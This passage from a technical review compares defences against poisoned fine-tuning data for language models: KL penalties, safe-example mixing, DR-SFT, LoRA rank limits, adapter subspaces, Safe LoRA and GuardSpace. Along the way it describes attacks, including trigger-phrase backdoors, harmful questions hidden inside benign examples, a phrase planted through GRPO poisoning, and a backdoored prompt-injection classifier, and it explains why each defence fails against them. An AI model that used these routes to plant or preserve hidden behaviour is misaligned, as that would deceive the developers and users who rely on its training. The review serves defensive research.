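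It removed much less of the narrow misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues count this reduction as a drawback, because they use narrow misalignment to test whether a customer could still teach the model something unusual. A developer worried about poisoned data would want the reduction to be complete, but over a third of the 7B model's answers to medical questions were still harmful.

The result depends heavily on λ. These are the percentages of misaligned answers from the 7B model at other strengths:

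| λ | Legal data, general questions | Legal data, same subject | Medical data, general questions | Medical data, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

At λ = 0.03 the penalty is too weak to prevent most of the broad misalignment, and at 0.3 the model learns almost nothing from the data. The useful range is narrow, and a developer would have to find it by trial and error.

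Each score comes from a single run. The legal result at λ = 0.1 is 2.2% in the main comparison and 3.0% in this one, which gives some idea of how much the scores vary. That variation is too small to explain a fall from 25% to 2 or 3%, but it makes small differences between methods unreliable. All the models also come from one family. When GPT-4o re-scored a subset of the answers, the absolute scores shifted but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

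A larger limitation is that every example in each harmful dataset was harmful. An attacker who can only add a few examples to a clean dataset creates a different problem, and none of these four datasets contained a trigger. The experiment shows that an output penalty can limit how far the effects of bad training data spread to other topics, but it doesn't test whether the penalty stops a backdoor.

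### What the penalty stopped the model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues also trained the 7B model on harmless tasks, one of which was to simplify arithmetic expressions. The symbols had their usual meanings in the easiest version, but the team changed those meanings in the three harder ones. For example, swapping addition and multiplication makes "4 + 2" equal 8.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave exact answers 30% to 38% of the time on the three hard versions. With the KL penalty at λ = 0.1, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. On the easy version, it scored 48% with the penalty and 37% after ordinary fine-tuning.

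The reference model assigns almost all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so it gives the new answer very little. If the new answer's probability is one in a million, the balance formula gives a probability of about 69% in the trained model for λ = 0.1. A solution that needs three such tokens would be right about a third of the time. This explains some difficulty but not a complete failure, so the penalty was probably stronger in practice than its nominal value suggests. One possible reason is that some programs average the loss over the tokens in an example but sum the divergence, which would make λ = 0.1 act like λ = 5 for a 50-token answer. Another is that one pass over the data may not have been enough to reach the balance point. In either case, the same λ may have quite a different effect in another training program.

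The penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no exact answers. It scored 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The answers are phrases from the passage, so the reference model may already have given the right words a fair probability. The three-point gain may be real, since ordinary fine-tuning scores had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points across five random seeds, but these repeated runs did not include the KL penalty.

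A penalty on outputs resists learning the redefined symbols much more strongly than learning Faroese. Faroese is new to the model but hardly conflicts with its training data, whereas the redefined symbols contradict something that appears there many times. This suggests checking the reference model's probability for the correct answers before training. If that probability is close to zero on clean examples, a KL penalty is likely to prevent the model from learning them.

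### Feature distance and safe examples

A developer can also anchor the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. LDIFS, which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the squared distance between the activations of the trained and original models. Kaczér and colleagues applied it at every fifth layer. They also tried mixing safe examples into the training data without any penalty. The table compares the methods on the 7B model, with λ = 1 for LDIFS and safe examples equal to 5% of the harmful data.

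| Method | Misaligned general answers, legal data | Misaligned general answers, medical data | Misaligned medical answers, medical data | Incoherent general answers, legal data | Exact answers, hardest arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 19.8% | 51.7% | 22.7% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 1.6% | 35.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| LDIFS | 26.8% | 20.2% | 51.3% | 19.9% | 37.7% |
| Random safe examples | 2.3% | 4.4% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 38.2% |
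| Selected safe examples | 0.8% | 1.5% | 52.4% | 15.0% | 38.5% |

LDIFS had almost no effect at any of the five strengths the team tried, from 0.01 to 1. It also had no effect on the arithmetic, so the penalty was probably too small compared with the ordinary loss to restrain training. The team did not test whether a much stronger version would work.

Safe examples worked well, especially when the team selected them. The selection starts from a few models that the developer has deliberately misaligned on other data. For each question and answer in a general dataset, the program computes the average loss per token under those models and under the aligned model, then ranks the example by

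(loss under misaligned models − loss under aligned model) / (loss under aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops examples with very low losses from dominating. An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. High scores mark answers that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one doesn't. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the final version of the method removes them.

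Using 5% selected safe examples was less effective on the 32B model. It left between 0.3% and 7.9% of general answers misaligned, and the KL penalty did better on three of the four datasets. Raising the share of safe examples to 50% brought the rate of misaligned answers below 0.5% on all four.

Kaczér and colleagues recommend selected safe examples as the best method overall because they protect general behaviour without blocking new learning. When the data is poisoned, however, failing to block new learning is a weakness. On the 7B model, the harmful medical answers survived in full because nothing in the safe examples contradicted them. Safe examples work against emergent misalignment because they resemble the ordinary questions on which the bad behaviour appears. A backdoor would probably survive because the safe examples don't contain its trigger.

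One variant is close to an output penalty. The team had the original model answer questions from the general dataset. Training on answers sampled from a reference model has the same effect, on average, as minimising D_KL(q ‖ p) on those questions, so this variant anchors the model's outputs outside the harmful data. At 5%, it cut misaligned answers to between 0.8% and 4.5% on the 7B model and to between 0% and 11.4% on the 32B model. On the 32B model, it also led to fewer incoherent answers than random safe examples did.

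### Reinforcement learning with poisoned answers

A KL penalty did much worse in a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and is trained to favour those that earn a high reward. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) examined a decentralised version, where several computers share the answers their models write and each trains on all of them. The study used GRPO, a common method that compares a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update then raises or lowers the probability of every token in the answer according to that advantage.

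The attacker controlled one computer in four and submitted correct solutions to school mathematics problems, adding "All hail to the thief" to the start of each solution. The reward depended only on the final answer, so these solutions still earned full marks. The other computers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. Within 40 rounds of training without a defence, nearly all of these models' answers contained the phrase.

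Blagoev and colleagues repeated the attack with KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.1. Based on a plotted curve, they report that the penalty gave minimal protection and harmed learning when there was no attack. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on unpoisoned data and also found that the penalty harmed learning. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% with a penalty of λ = 0.1, and to 78% at 0.3. It did not rise at λ = 1.

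The failure is less surprising given the one-token table, where a penalty of 0.1 can leave a planted token at 99.6%. GRPO can strengthen the attack further. If only the three poisoned answers in a group of twelve are correct, each has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or 1.73. Training then reinforces the planted phrase 1.73 times as strongly as ordinary fine-tuning would, while the penalty stays the same. It also makes the nine honest answers, which lack the phrase, less likely.

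The success at λ = 0.1 in the misalignment study still needs explaining. The two studies used different models, training methods and attacks, and possibly different ways of adding up the divergence. Success also required different things of the model. It only had to copy the phrase as a fixed string, while broad misalignment requires a habit to spread to new questions. A penalty much too weak to stop the model from reproducing its training data may still reduce that spread, and the medical results fit this explanation.

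A hard limit on outputs did better against the planted phrase. Blagoev and colleagues had each computer reject any answer containing a token outside its own model's 50 most likely choices. This stopped both the phrase and an attack that inserted a malicious code library. It did not stop an attack that taught the models that 2 + 2 = 5, probably because "5" was already among the 50 most likely tokens at that point. The check also requires every computer to hold the same model.

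### When the penalty stops

A KL penalty acts only while it is part of the training objective. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment returns after minimal further training without the penalty. A developer who uses the penalty in only one stage of fine-tuning therefore can't rely on it to protect later stages. If the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, the customers' training runs have to include the penalty too.

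Soligo and colleagues also found that a model needs smaller weight changes to become generally misaligned than to become misaligned on only one topic. If that holds widely, a penalty on weight distance could favour broad misalignment over narrow misalignment, which would be a reason to prefer an output penalty for this problem.

### Stronger limits on the first few tokens

With a single λ for every token, the penalty that blocks harmful answers also blocks redefined arithmetic. Several newer methods vary the penalty's strength. Constrained fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024, varies it by token position. The first few words of a chat model's response usually determine whether it refuses or complies, so the method penalizes changes to those words most.

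An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, describe how it works. For each token in the training text, let ρ be the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. The method multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by

2/(1 + ρ^β)

At the start of training, ρ and the factor are both 1. As the trained model moves away from the reference, the factor shrinks at a rate that depends on β. The standard values of β are 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to the fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 1% to 50%, so that ρ is 50. The factor is then 0.25 if the token is in the first position, 0.0008 if it is in one of the next four, and 0.81 if it comes later.

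The factor never becomes negative, so the method, like clipping, slows the learning of a planted token but doesn't reverse it. The model could still learn the token after enough repetitions. The method also depends on the harmful text coming first.

### Adjusting the strength to the apparent risk

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the penalty according to how harmful the training data look. Their objective at step t is

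(1 − βₜ) · loss + βₜ · D_KL, where βₜ = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · sₜ

The risk signal sₜ runs from 0 for safe data to 1 for harmful data. With illustrative limits of 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty's weight relative to the loss is 0.11 for safe data and 9 for harmful data. A token with a probability of 1% under the reference model would end at 99% if the data is safe and 6% if it is harmful.

The signal comes from either a linear classifier or a separate language model. The classifier uses the reference model's activations just before it would start to answer to predict whether the answer would be harmful. The language model grades answers from 1 to 5. The signal can cover one example or a whole batch. If it is averaged over a batch of 32, one harmful example raises it by at most 0.03, so each example needs its own score when poisoned examples are rare.

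The team first fine-tuned five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 harmful questions and answers for 20 passes. Ordinary training raised attack success to about 97%. Constrained fine-tuning kept it to 4–14%, and the adaptive penalty kept it to 2–9%, close to the models' original rates. Lisa, a method that alternates between new data and safety data while penalising changes in the weights, left attack success at 63–69%. The experiment is one of the few direct comparisons between a weight penalty and output limits, though it covers only one version of each.

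They also tested a backdoor. The training data contained 150 harmful questions answered with refusals, and 150 that included a nonsense trigger phrase and were given harmful answers. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Model | Ordinary training | Constrained fine-tuning | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.7% | 42.3% | 7.0% |
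| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3% | 46.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.3% | 44.3% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.0% | 9.3% | 8.0% |

The attack failed on Phi-3.5-mini even without a defence, so we can learn little about the defences from the last row. On the other four models, the adaptive penalty was clearly the best of the three.

Without the trigger, Qwen2.5-7B answered 17% of harmful questions before fine-tuning. Ordinary training on the refusals cut this to 3%, but training with the adaptive penalty cut it only to 12%. The refusals were answers to harmful questions, so the risk signal was high, and the penalty kept the model from learning them too.

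The method also worked less well when the attacker trained the model to call itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success was 23% after ordinary training and 16% with the penalty. Such examples can teach obedience without containing anything harmful, so the risk signal would have little to detect. It would probably miss a planted false fact or a preference for one company entirely. Like a filter, the adaptive penalty requires the developer to know what kind of poison to look for. Its advantage over a filter is that a wrong score changes the strength of the training instead of deleting the example.

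### Comparing two reference models

An and colleagues designed an attack against defences that judge each training example as a whole or protect only the first tokens. The attack places a harmful question and answer inside an otherwise useful example, and the harmful answer never comes first. For instance, an example might ask how many pages of a book someone has left to read, then how to break into a car, and answer both. Two models that developers use to filter harmful data blocked far fewer of these examples than of the same harmful questions on their own, and they blocked even fewer as more harmless questions were added.

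Their defence, DR-SFT (dual-reference supervised fine-tuning), decides token by token. It compares the trusted reference model with a second one that the developer has deliberately made unsafe by training it on 2,500 harmful examples. If the unsafe model finds a token much more likely than the trusted one does, the token is probably part of a harmful answer. At the setting the team used, the method multiplies each token's gradient by approximately

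min(1, 2a/(a + b))

where a is the trusted model's probability for the token and b is the unsafe model's. If both give it the same probability, the factor is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If the trusted model gives 1% and the unsafe model 50%, the factor is 0.04.

The table shows attack success after ordinary training, constrained fine-tuning and DR-SFT, in that order. The harmful examples come from the same collection in every row.

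| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions alone | 87.8 / 25.2 / 2.1% | 91.5 / 10.1 / 3.9% | 95.1 / 21.5 / 1.8% |
| Hidden among mathematics problems | 42.2 / 20.3 / 1.3% | 91.5 / 51.8 / 42.0% | 81.2 / 51.8 / 33.3% |
| Hidden among dialogue summaries | 77.2 / 74.7 / 48.7% | 90.0 / 82.7 / 75.4% | 83.3 / 74.1 / 40.9% |
| Backdoor, with a mathematics problem as the trigger | 85.5 / 67.6 / 26.3% | 91.2 / 80.8 / 19.6% | Not tested |

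DR-SFT nearly eliminated the attack when the harmful questions stood alone. When they were hidden, it did so only for Llama-2, and in most other cases the attack still succeeded far too often for a model in public use. DR-SFT still did better than constrained fine-tuning in every case. In the tests with hidden questions, its scores on the useful task ranged from about 4 points below ordinary training to 1 point above.

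These tests hid a harmful question in every training example. With Qwen2.5-7B and mathematics problems, the team also tried smaller shares:

| Share of examples with a hidden harmful question | Ordinary training | Constrained fine-tuning | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.2% | 51.8% | 33.3% |
| 5% | 51.5% | 36.4% | 29.6% |
| 1% | 31.8% | 27.2% | 16.3% |

The last row is the closest any of these studies comes to light poisoning, with about 80 poisoned examples in a dataset of roughly 8,000 (1%). Even then, DR-SFT only halved the attack's success, and constrained fine-tuning barely reduced it.

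Part of DR-SFT's advantage over constrained fine-tuning depends on the learning-rate schedule. The main experiments on Llama-2 started at the full learning rate. When the team raised the rate gradually over the first ten steps, attack success with harmful questions alone fell from 25.2% to 6.1% for constrained fine-tuning and from 60.9% to 17.8% for Lisa. DR-SFT stayed at 2.1%. A developer who controls the schedule can therefore get much of the benefit from constrained fine-tuning, which is simpler, at least against undisguised attacks.

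DR-SFT has the same two weaknesses as the other variable-strength methods. It never pulls the model back, so at a factor of 0.04, 25 copies of a token move it about as far as one copy would in ordinary training. It also protects only against harms the unsafe model has learned. If an attacker teaches the model to switch to German after a trigger, both reference models will probably give the German words the same low probability, so the factor will be close to 1.

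The unsafe model takes little compute or data to train. With Qwen2.5-7B, training took about a minute on four H200 processors. In one test, cutting the harmful examples from 2,500 to 500 raised attack success only from 14.3% to 15.1%, though cutting them to 250 raised it to 19.8%.

### Using an output penalty in practice

A plain KL penalty remains the most general of these methods against a planted behaviour that the developer can't describe in advance, because it needs no definition of harm. The developer should first check whether the training program averages or sums the divergence over tokens, then try several values of λ. In the misalignment results, the penalty went from too weak to too strong between λ = 0.03 and λ = 0.3, so steps much larger than threefold could miss the useful range.

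The penalty should also cover prompts from outside the new data. The reference model's predictions serve as the targets, so nobody has to write answers, and the developer can use many more prompts than a hand-checked trusted set would contain. Adding these prompts protects general behaviour better than using training inputs alone, but it does not protect against an unknown trigger.

The reference model doesn't change during training, so if the training texts are fixed, the program can compute its predictions for them before training begins. An and colleagues did this for about 8,000 examples in 52 seconds on the same four processors. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step, so the program has to run the reference model each time.

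## Restricting the directions in which the weights can move

A subspace constraint lets the weights move only in chosen directions. If the planted behaviour needs a change that lies wholly outside those directions, the model can't learn it, however many times the poison is repeated. A distance penalty discourages movement and clipping slows it, but an attacker with enough copies of the poison can still push the weights in any direction. LoRA also restricts updates, though developers use it to save memory, not for security.

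### What LoRA limits

LoRA's update to a frozen weight matrix W is the product of two smaller matrices:

ΔW = BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank, r, is often 8 or 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA with r = 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many.

A rank-16 LoRA update can respond to only 16 independent directions in a layer's input and can change the layer's output along only 16. Training determines which directions these are, so LoRA limits only their number.

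A backdoor may need only a rank-1 update to a layer's weights. Suppose the trigger adds a component along a direction v to the layer's input, ordinary inputs have no such component, and adding a vector u to the layer's output produces the attacker's behaviour. The update ΔW = uvᵀ then adds u when the trigger is present and nothing otherwise. Together, u and v contain 8,192 numbers, a sixteenth of the adapter's parameters. In a real network the trigger overlaps with ordinary features, so a backdoor may need more parameters than this, but limiting their number does little by itself to prevent one.

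### Whether low rank resists poison

Low rank could still slow a backdoor down. Training normally starts with B at zero and A filled with small random numbers. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the first step of gradient descent gives

ΔW = −η · G · AᵀA

where full fine-tuning would give −ηG. The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in the r input directions the random numbers happen to pick out. With r = 16 and 4,096 dimensions, those directions contain on average 0.4% of the squared length of any given trigger direction. The factor also scales what remains, by an amount that grows with the variance of the random numbers. Rank and initialisation therefore both affect how quickly LoRA starts to learn a trigger. The obstacle is temporary, because later steps change A as well and can turn it towards the trigger.

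*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) analyses LoRA's training mathematically and concludes that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but suffers more from poison meant to cause general damage. The paper identifies rank and initialisation as the settings that matter most. A plausible reason for the difference is that a low-rank update has little room to store an exception, such as a backdoor, alongside the main task. The same limit would force the model to compromise between clean and mislabelled examples, as the heavily penalised spam classifier did in Koh and colleagues' experiments. LoRA's resistance to backdoors is only partial, since LoRA models still learned them at high rates when 2% of the training data was poison.

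*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) later showed that a few poisoned examples can be enough to backdoor a LoRA adapter. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The training set had 546 clean examples. The backdoor made the classifier pass any input that began with a certain phrase. Up to 10 poisoned examples had almost no effect, but 15 gave an average success rate of 31%, 20 gave 73% and 24 gave 94%. With 25, about 4% of the training set, the backdoor worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 95%.

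With 25 poisoned examples, the attack's success rate averaged 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy hardly changed. A developer whose task needs only rank 8 therefore gets some protection by using it. But at rank 16 the success rate rose from almost zero with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25, so an attacker could probably overcome the lower rank by adding a few more.

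Larger models were easier to attack. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, five poisoned examples gave 58% success, compared with none on the smaller model, and 15 gave nearly complete success. The choice of trigger also mattered. On the small model, a second phrase built from common words reached only 79% with 25 examples. These results come from one preprint and one narrow task with a one-word answer, which is probably easier to corrupt than open-ended writing.

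### Directions taken from trusted adapters

The developer has to fix the directions before training on the new data so that an attacker cannot influence them. *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express* (Polly, 2026) takes the directions from existing adapters for legitimate tasks. The idea is that useful updates resemble one another and occupy only a small part of the space of possible updates, so a poisoned objective may need a change that no combination of these adapters can produce.

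In outline, the method works like this.

1. Collect trusted adapters for one base model. Polly used 196 public LoRA adapters for Flan-T5-Large, a Google language model with about 780 million parameters.
2. Estimate the subspace they share, which amounts to finding an average update M and a set of directions D₁, D₂ and so on in which the adapters differ from it.
3. Restrict the new update to ΔW = M + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z₁₂₈D₁₂₈.
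4. Train only the 128 coordinates z, and leave M and the directions fixed.

If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, gradient descent changes each coordinate by −η times the component of the gradient along its corresponding direction. The part of a poisoned gradient outside the subspace has no effect on the model. The whole update has 128 trainable numbers, about a thousandth as many as ordinary LoRA trains for the single matrix above.

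Polly first checked that the pool's adapters share a subspace. Between 30% and 38% of an adapter's length (the size of its weights) made no functional difference on the tasks tested. The part that mattered lay in a low-dimensional space common to the pool. On clean classification data, training the 128 coordinates matched full LoRA fine-tuning with the same data and number of steps.

The two methods' results diverged when Polly inverted labels in the training data to teach the model wrong answers. With LoRA, accuracy (the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one) fell to between 3% and 26%. The constrained model's accuracy stayed between 62% and 96% on tasks that the pool covered.

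Polly then tested a backdoor attacker who knew about the subspace and optimised the attack within it. On one task, the attacker wanted an output unlike anything the pool's adapters produced, and the backdoor worked 8% of the time, compared with 100% under LoRA. On another, the attacker's output matched a common behaviour in the pool, and the backdoor worked 85% of the time. Polly suggests that protection depends on how close the attacker's target is to the pool, but says that two tasks can't establish this. The pattern makes sense because, if many adapters in the pool teach the model to answer "positive", the subspace has to contain updates that produce that answer, and the attacker only needs to tie one of them to a trigger.

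### What a partial overlap lets through

Few planted behaviours will lie entirely outside the permitted subspace, so the effect of a small overlap matters. In a linear model whose response to the trigger is the component of its weights along a direction t, unconstrained weights need to move 1 unit along t to give the full response. If 10% of t's length lies inside the subspace, the constrained weights need to move 10 units along the overlapping direction to give the same response.

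Learning is also slower, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor of 10. In the example from the first section, with a learning rate of 0.1, thirty appearances of the poison moved the response 96% of the way to the attacker's value. With a 10% overlap, thirty appearances move it only 3% of the way, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. An overlap of c multiplies the number of appearances needed by about 1/c². A random direction in a million-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 1% with a 128-dimensional subspace, which would raise the number roughly 8,000-fold, but an attacker who can study the pool will not choose a random direction.

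Clean data should help the defender here, but the calculation leaves it out. Moving the weights 10 units along a direction that legitimate tasks use would disturb ordinary answers, and training on the clean examples would counteract that movement. This protection is absent if every example in the dataset is poisoned.

Restricting the directions in which the weights can move also doesn't limit how far they move. Polly uses the affine span of the pool, meaning every combination of adapters whose coefficients add up to 1, and those coefficients can be negative or very large. If two adapters sit at 1 and 3 on a line, coefficients of −4 and 5 give an update at 11, far outside the range between them. Polly acknowledges that the subspace contains such extrapolations and that some could be harmful. A developer could limit each coordinate to the range it takes within the pool. In the linear example,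 this would block the backdoor if the pool's adapters never move more than 3 units along the overlapping direction. The published abstract and introduction don't mention such a limit, so how much it would hinder legitimate learning remains an open question.

### A warning signal, and what the method assumes

If the constrained model's training loss does not fall, the developer has a reason to inspect the dataset, because the model may be failing to fit bad data. In Polly's experiments, the training loss on garbage data was 120 times the loss on clean data.

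The signal is much weaker when poison is rare. If poisoned examples have 120 times the loss of clean ones and make up 1% of the data, the average loss is 2.2 times the clean value. At 0.1% it is only 12% higher, which ordinary variation between datasets could hide. Checking each example's loss separately would work better, but a genuine task that the pool doesn't cover will also produce high losses, so they show that the data don't fit the pool but not that the data are poisoned.

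The method hurts performance most on tasks that the pool covers poorly, where Polly found that unconstrained fine-tuning did better. With a weight penalty, a developer could lower λ and learn part of the new task, but here the weights can't move in the missing directions until someone adds suitable adapters to the pool.

The pool must also be clean, which is hard to ensure for adapters from public sites. In Lelle's tests, a weight statistic that identified every backdoored adapter at 1.5 billion parameters performed only modestly better than chance at 7 billion. One bad adapter among 196 might not put its backdoor into the subspace, because 128 directions can't capture everything that distinguishes 196 adapters, but several adapters with the same backdoor would be more likely to.

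The evidence is also limited. It comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher, who tested one model that is small by current standards and ran the adaptive attack on two tasks. Polly has published the code and data, so others can repeat the tests on a larger model.

### Safe LoRA

Most developers don't have hundreds of good adapters for their model. Several methods instead derive the permitted directions from the model's own safety training. These methods are designed only to keep the model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on data that contains harmful answers, not to stop it from learning a planted falsehood or a preference for one company.

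Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects an adapter after training. It needs both the base model, from before safety training, and the aligned model, from after it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, built a version that treats each weight matrix as follows.

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned ones: V = W_aligned − W_base.
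2. Compute C = VVᵀ/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest factor by which V can stretch an input.
3. Multiply the adapter's update D by C, and measure the cosine of the angle between D and CD. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace D with CD. Otherwise leave D alone.

Multiplying an update by C can shrink the components it keeps, so it is not a pure projection. Suppose V acts on three output directions with relative strengths of 1, 0.3 and 0. C multiplies an update's components in those directions by the squares of these strengths, 1, 0.09 and 0. An update of (1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 0.09, 0), and its length falls from 1.73 to 1.00. The update loses 91% of its movement in the second direction, even though that direction is part of the alignment change. The cosine between the original and the new update is 0.63, so a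 threshold of 0.5 would leave the update unchanged and a threshold of 0.7 would replace it.

Because the method works on a finished adapter, a developer can apply it to someone else's adapter without seeing the training data. *AsFT*, a related method from 2025, applies a similar idea during training. It uses the difference between aligned and unaligned weights as its anchor and penalises movement away from that direction, which is a softer constraint. *AsFT* is based on the observation that changes along this direction preserve safety, while changes perpendicular to it quickly damage safety.

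### GuardSpace

GuardSpace starts from inputs instead of weights. The developer collects harmful prompts that the model already refuses and allows only updates that leave the model's processing of those prompts unchanged. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, describes the method's two parts.

The first part sets the adapter's initial weights. The program runs the harmful prompts through the model and records the inputs X that reach each layer. It multiplies the layer's weights by XXᵀ and splits the result into components ranked by size. The large components most affect how the layer handles harmful prompts, so the program freezes them and initialises the adapter from the 128 smallest.

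The second part is a projector P that removes from the update any response to the recorded inputs. In place of BA, the layer uses BAP, where P keeps only input directions in which the recorded inputs have no component. Therefore

BAP · X = 0

however B and A change during training. Suppose a layer has three inputs and the harmful prompts produce (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). P then keeps only the third direction, so an update row of (a, b, c) becomes (0, 0, c). The layer's response to both harmful prompts stays the same. A task input of (0.5, 0, 2) changes the response by 2c, so the model can still learn. A harmful prompt that the developer didn't collect, such as (1, 0, 0.3), changes it by 0.3c, so the protection there is only partial.

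If every layer satisfies the equation exactly, the model's first word in reply to a recorded prompt can't change, which helps to preserve refusals. This guarantee doesn't extend to later words, which produce new inputs that P may not cover. Even for the first word, the guarantee is likely to be approximate. A few hundred prompts of 20 tokens each give more recorded vectors than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, and these may leave no direction completely unused. The program then has to treat rarely used directions as if they were unused.

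Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems mixed with unsafe examples. The table shows the percentage of unseen malicious prompts that each model answered unsafely. The original model answered 2.4% of them unsafely and solved 13.8% of the mathematics problems.

| Unsafe share of training data | LoRA | Safe LoRA | *AsFT* | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
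| 5% | 40.8% | 22.8% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 36.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 15% | 34.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 20.8% | 2.4% |
| Average mathematics accuracy | 24.5% | 23.8% | 24.3% | 25.9% |

GuardSpace kept harmful answers near their original level at every share of poisoned data, with no loss of accuracy on average. LoRA's drop at 15% most likely reflects variation between runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between GuardSpace and Safe LoRA is far larger.

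Most of the protection comes from the projector. With 10% unsafe data, the projector alone gave a harmful score of 5.2%, while the special initialisation alone gave 52.0%, nearly as bad as plain LoRA. Using more prompts lowered the score from 24.8% with 120 prompts to between 4% and 6% with about 220, after which it levelled off.

The loss in accuracy varied between models. On Gemma-2-9B, GuardSpace held the harmful score to 2.8%, but mathematics accuracy fell to 70.2%, from 77.2% before any fine-tuning. Plain LoRA also lowered accuracy, to 69.8%, so the loss seems to come mainly from the training data. Safe LoRA avoided almost all of it, with an accuracy of 77.0%, perhaps by undoing more of the fine-tuning.

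These tests mixed in openly harmful examples without a trigger, and the main experiments include no attacker who knows the defence. A trigger could be a problem for GuardSpace. In the three-input example, a trigger that adds a component in the third direction reaches the part of the layer that can still change, so the model could learn to comply when the trigger is present and refuse otherwise. The developer would have to know the trigger to add it to the recorded prompts.

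### Projection compared with simply shrinking the update

Projection removes most of an update, so its effect may depend on the direction it keeps or only on how much it shrinks the update. Lee and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B, using their Safe LoRA-style projection at τ = 1, where it applies to essentially every update. As a control, they scaled each original update down to the length that projection left, 8% to 17% of the original, without changing its direction.

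Four attackers trained adapters on 100 harmful examples. Two used ordinary fine-tuning. One of these trained adapters on all seven weight matrices in each layer for five passes, and the other trained them on only the attention matrices for three passes. The remaining two attackers were adaptive and shaped their updates to survive a repair. The table shows how often the model refused harmful requests afterwards. The original model refused 92–96% of them.

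| Repair | Ordinary, all matrices | Ordinary, attention only | Adaptive, spread over many directions | Adaptive, strongest directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2–6% |
| Projection | 88–96% | 80–94% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Shrinking to the same length | 48–78% | 28–70% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Projection onto a random subspace | 2–36% | 2–22% | 44–78% | 94–96% |

Projection clearly did better than shrinking against the ordinary attackers, so the alignment directions contain information about safety. Shrinking worked just as well against the adaptive attackers. In the last column, even projecting onto a random subspace worked as well, though it kept 42–46% of the update's length.

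The adaptive results are limited evidence about projection, because Lee and colleagues designed both attacks against a different repair, which deletes the two strongest directions of an update. The spread attack defeated that repair completely, while the other attack mostly failed against it. Both produced updates less than 40% as long as those of the ordinary attacker with adapters on all matrices. Short updates are probably easier to cancel by shrinking, which would explain why the choice of direction stopped mattering. The experiment shows that projection's advantage depends on the attack, but it did not include an attacker who targets the alignment directions themselves.

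The measurements are also coarse. Each score comes from 50 prompts, so if the true rate were 90%, the measured rate would typically be off by about four points. The last column uses two adapters instead of three, and all the results come from one model.

The threshold matters as much as the method. Against the ordinary attackers, projection restored refusal rates to at most 4% at τ = 0.5 and to between 6% and 80% at τ = 0.7. Only τ = 1 gave consistently good results, but it discards at least 83% of the update. In the one-weight model, shrinking a change to between 8% and 17% of its size corresponds to a penalty with λ between about 5 and 12, which would also suppress most legitimate learning. The adapters in this comparison were trained on only harmful examples, so it doesn't show how much useful skill either repair would have removed.

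### Closing one route can leave another open

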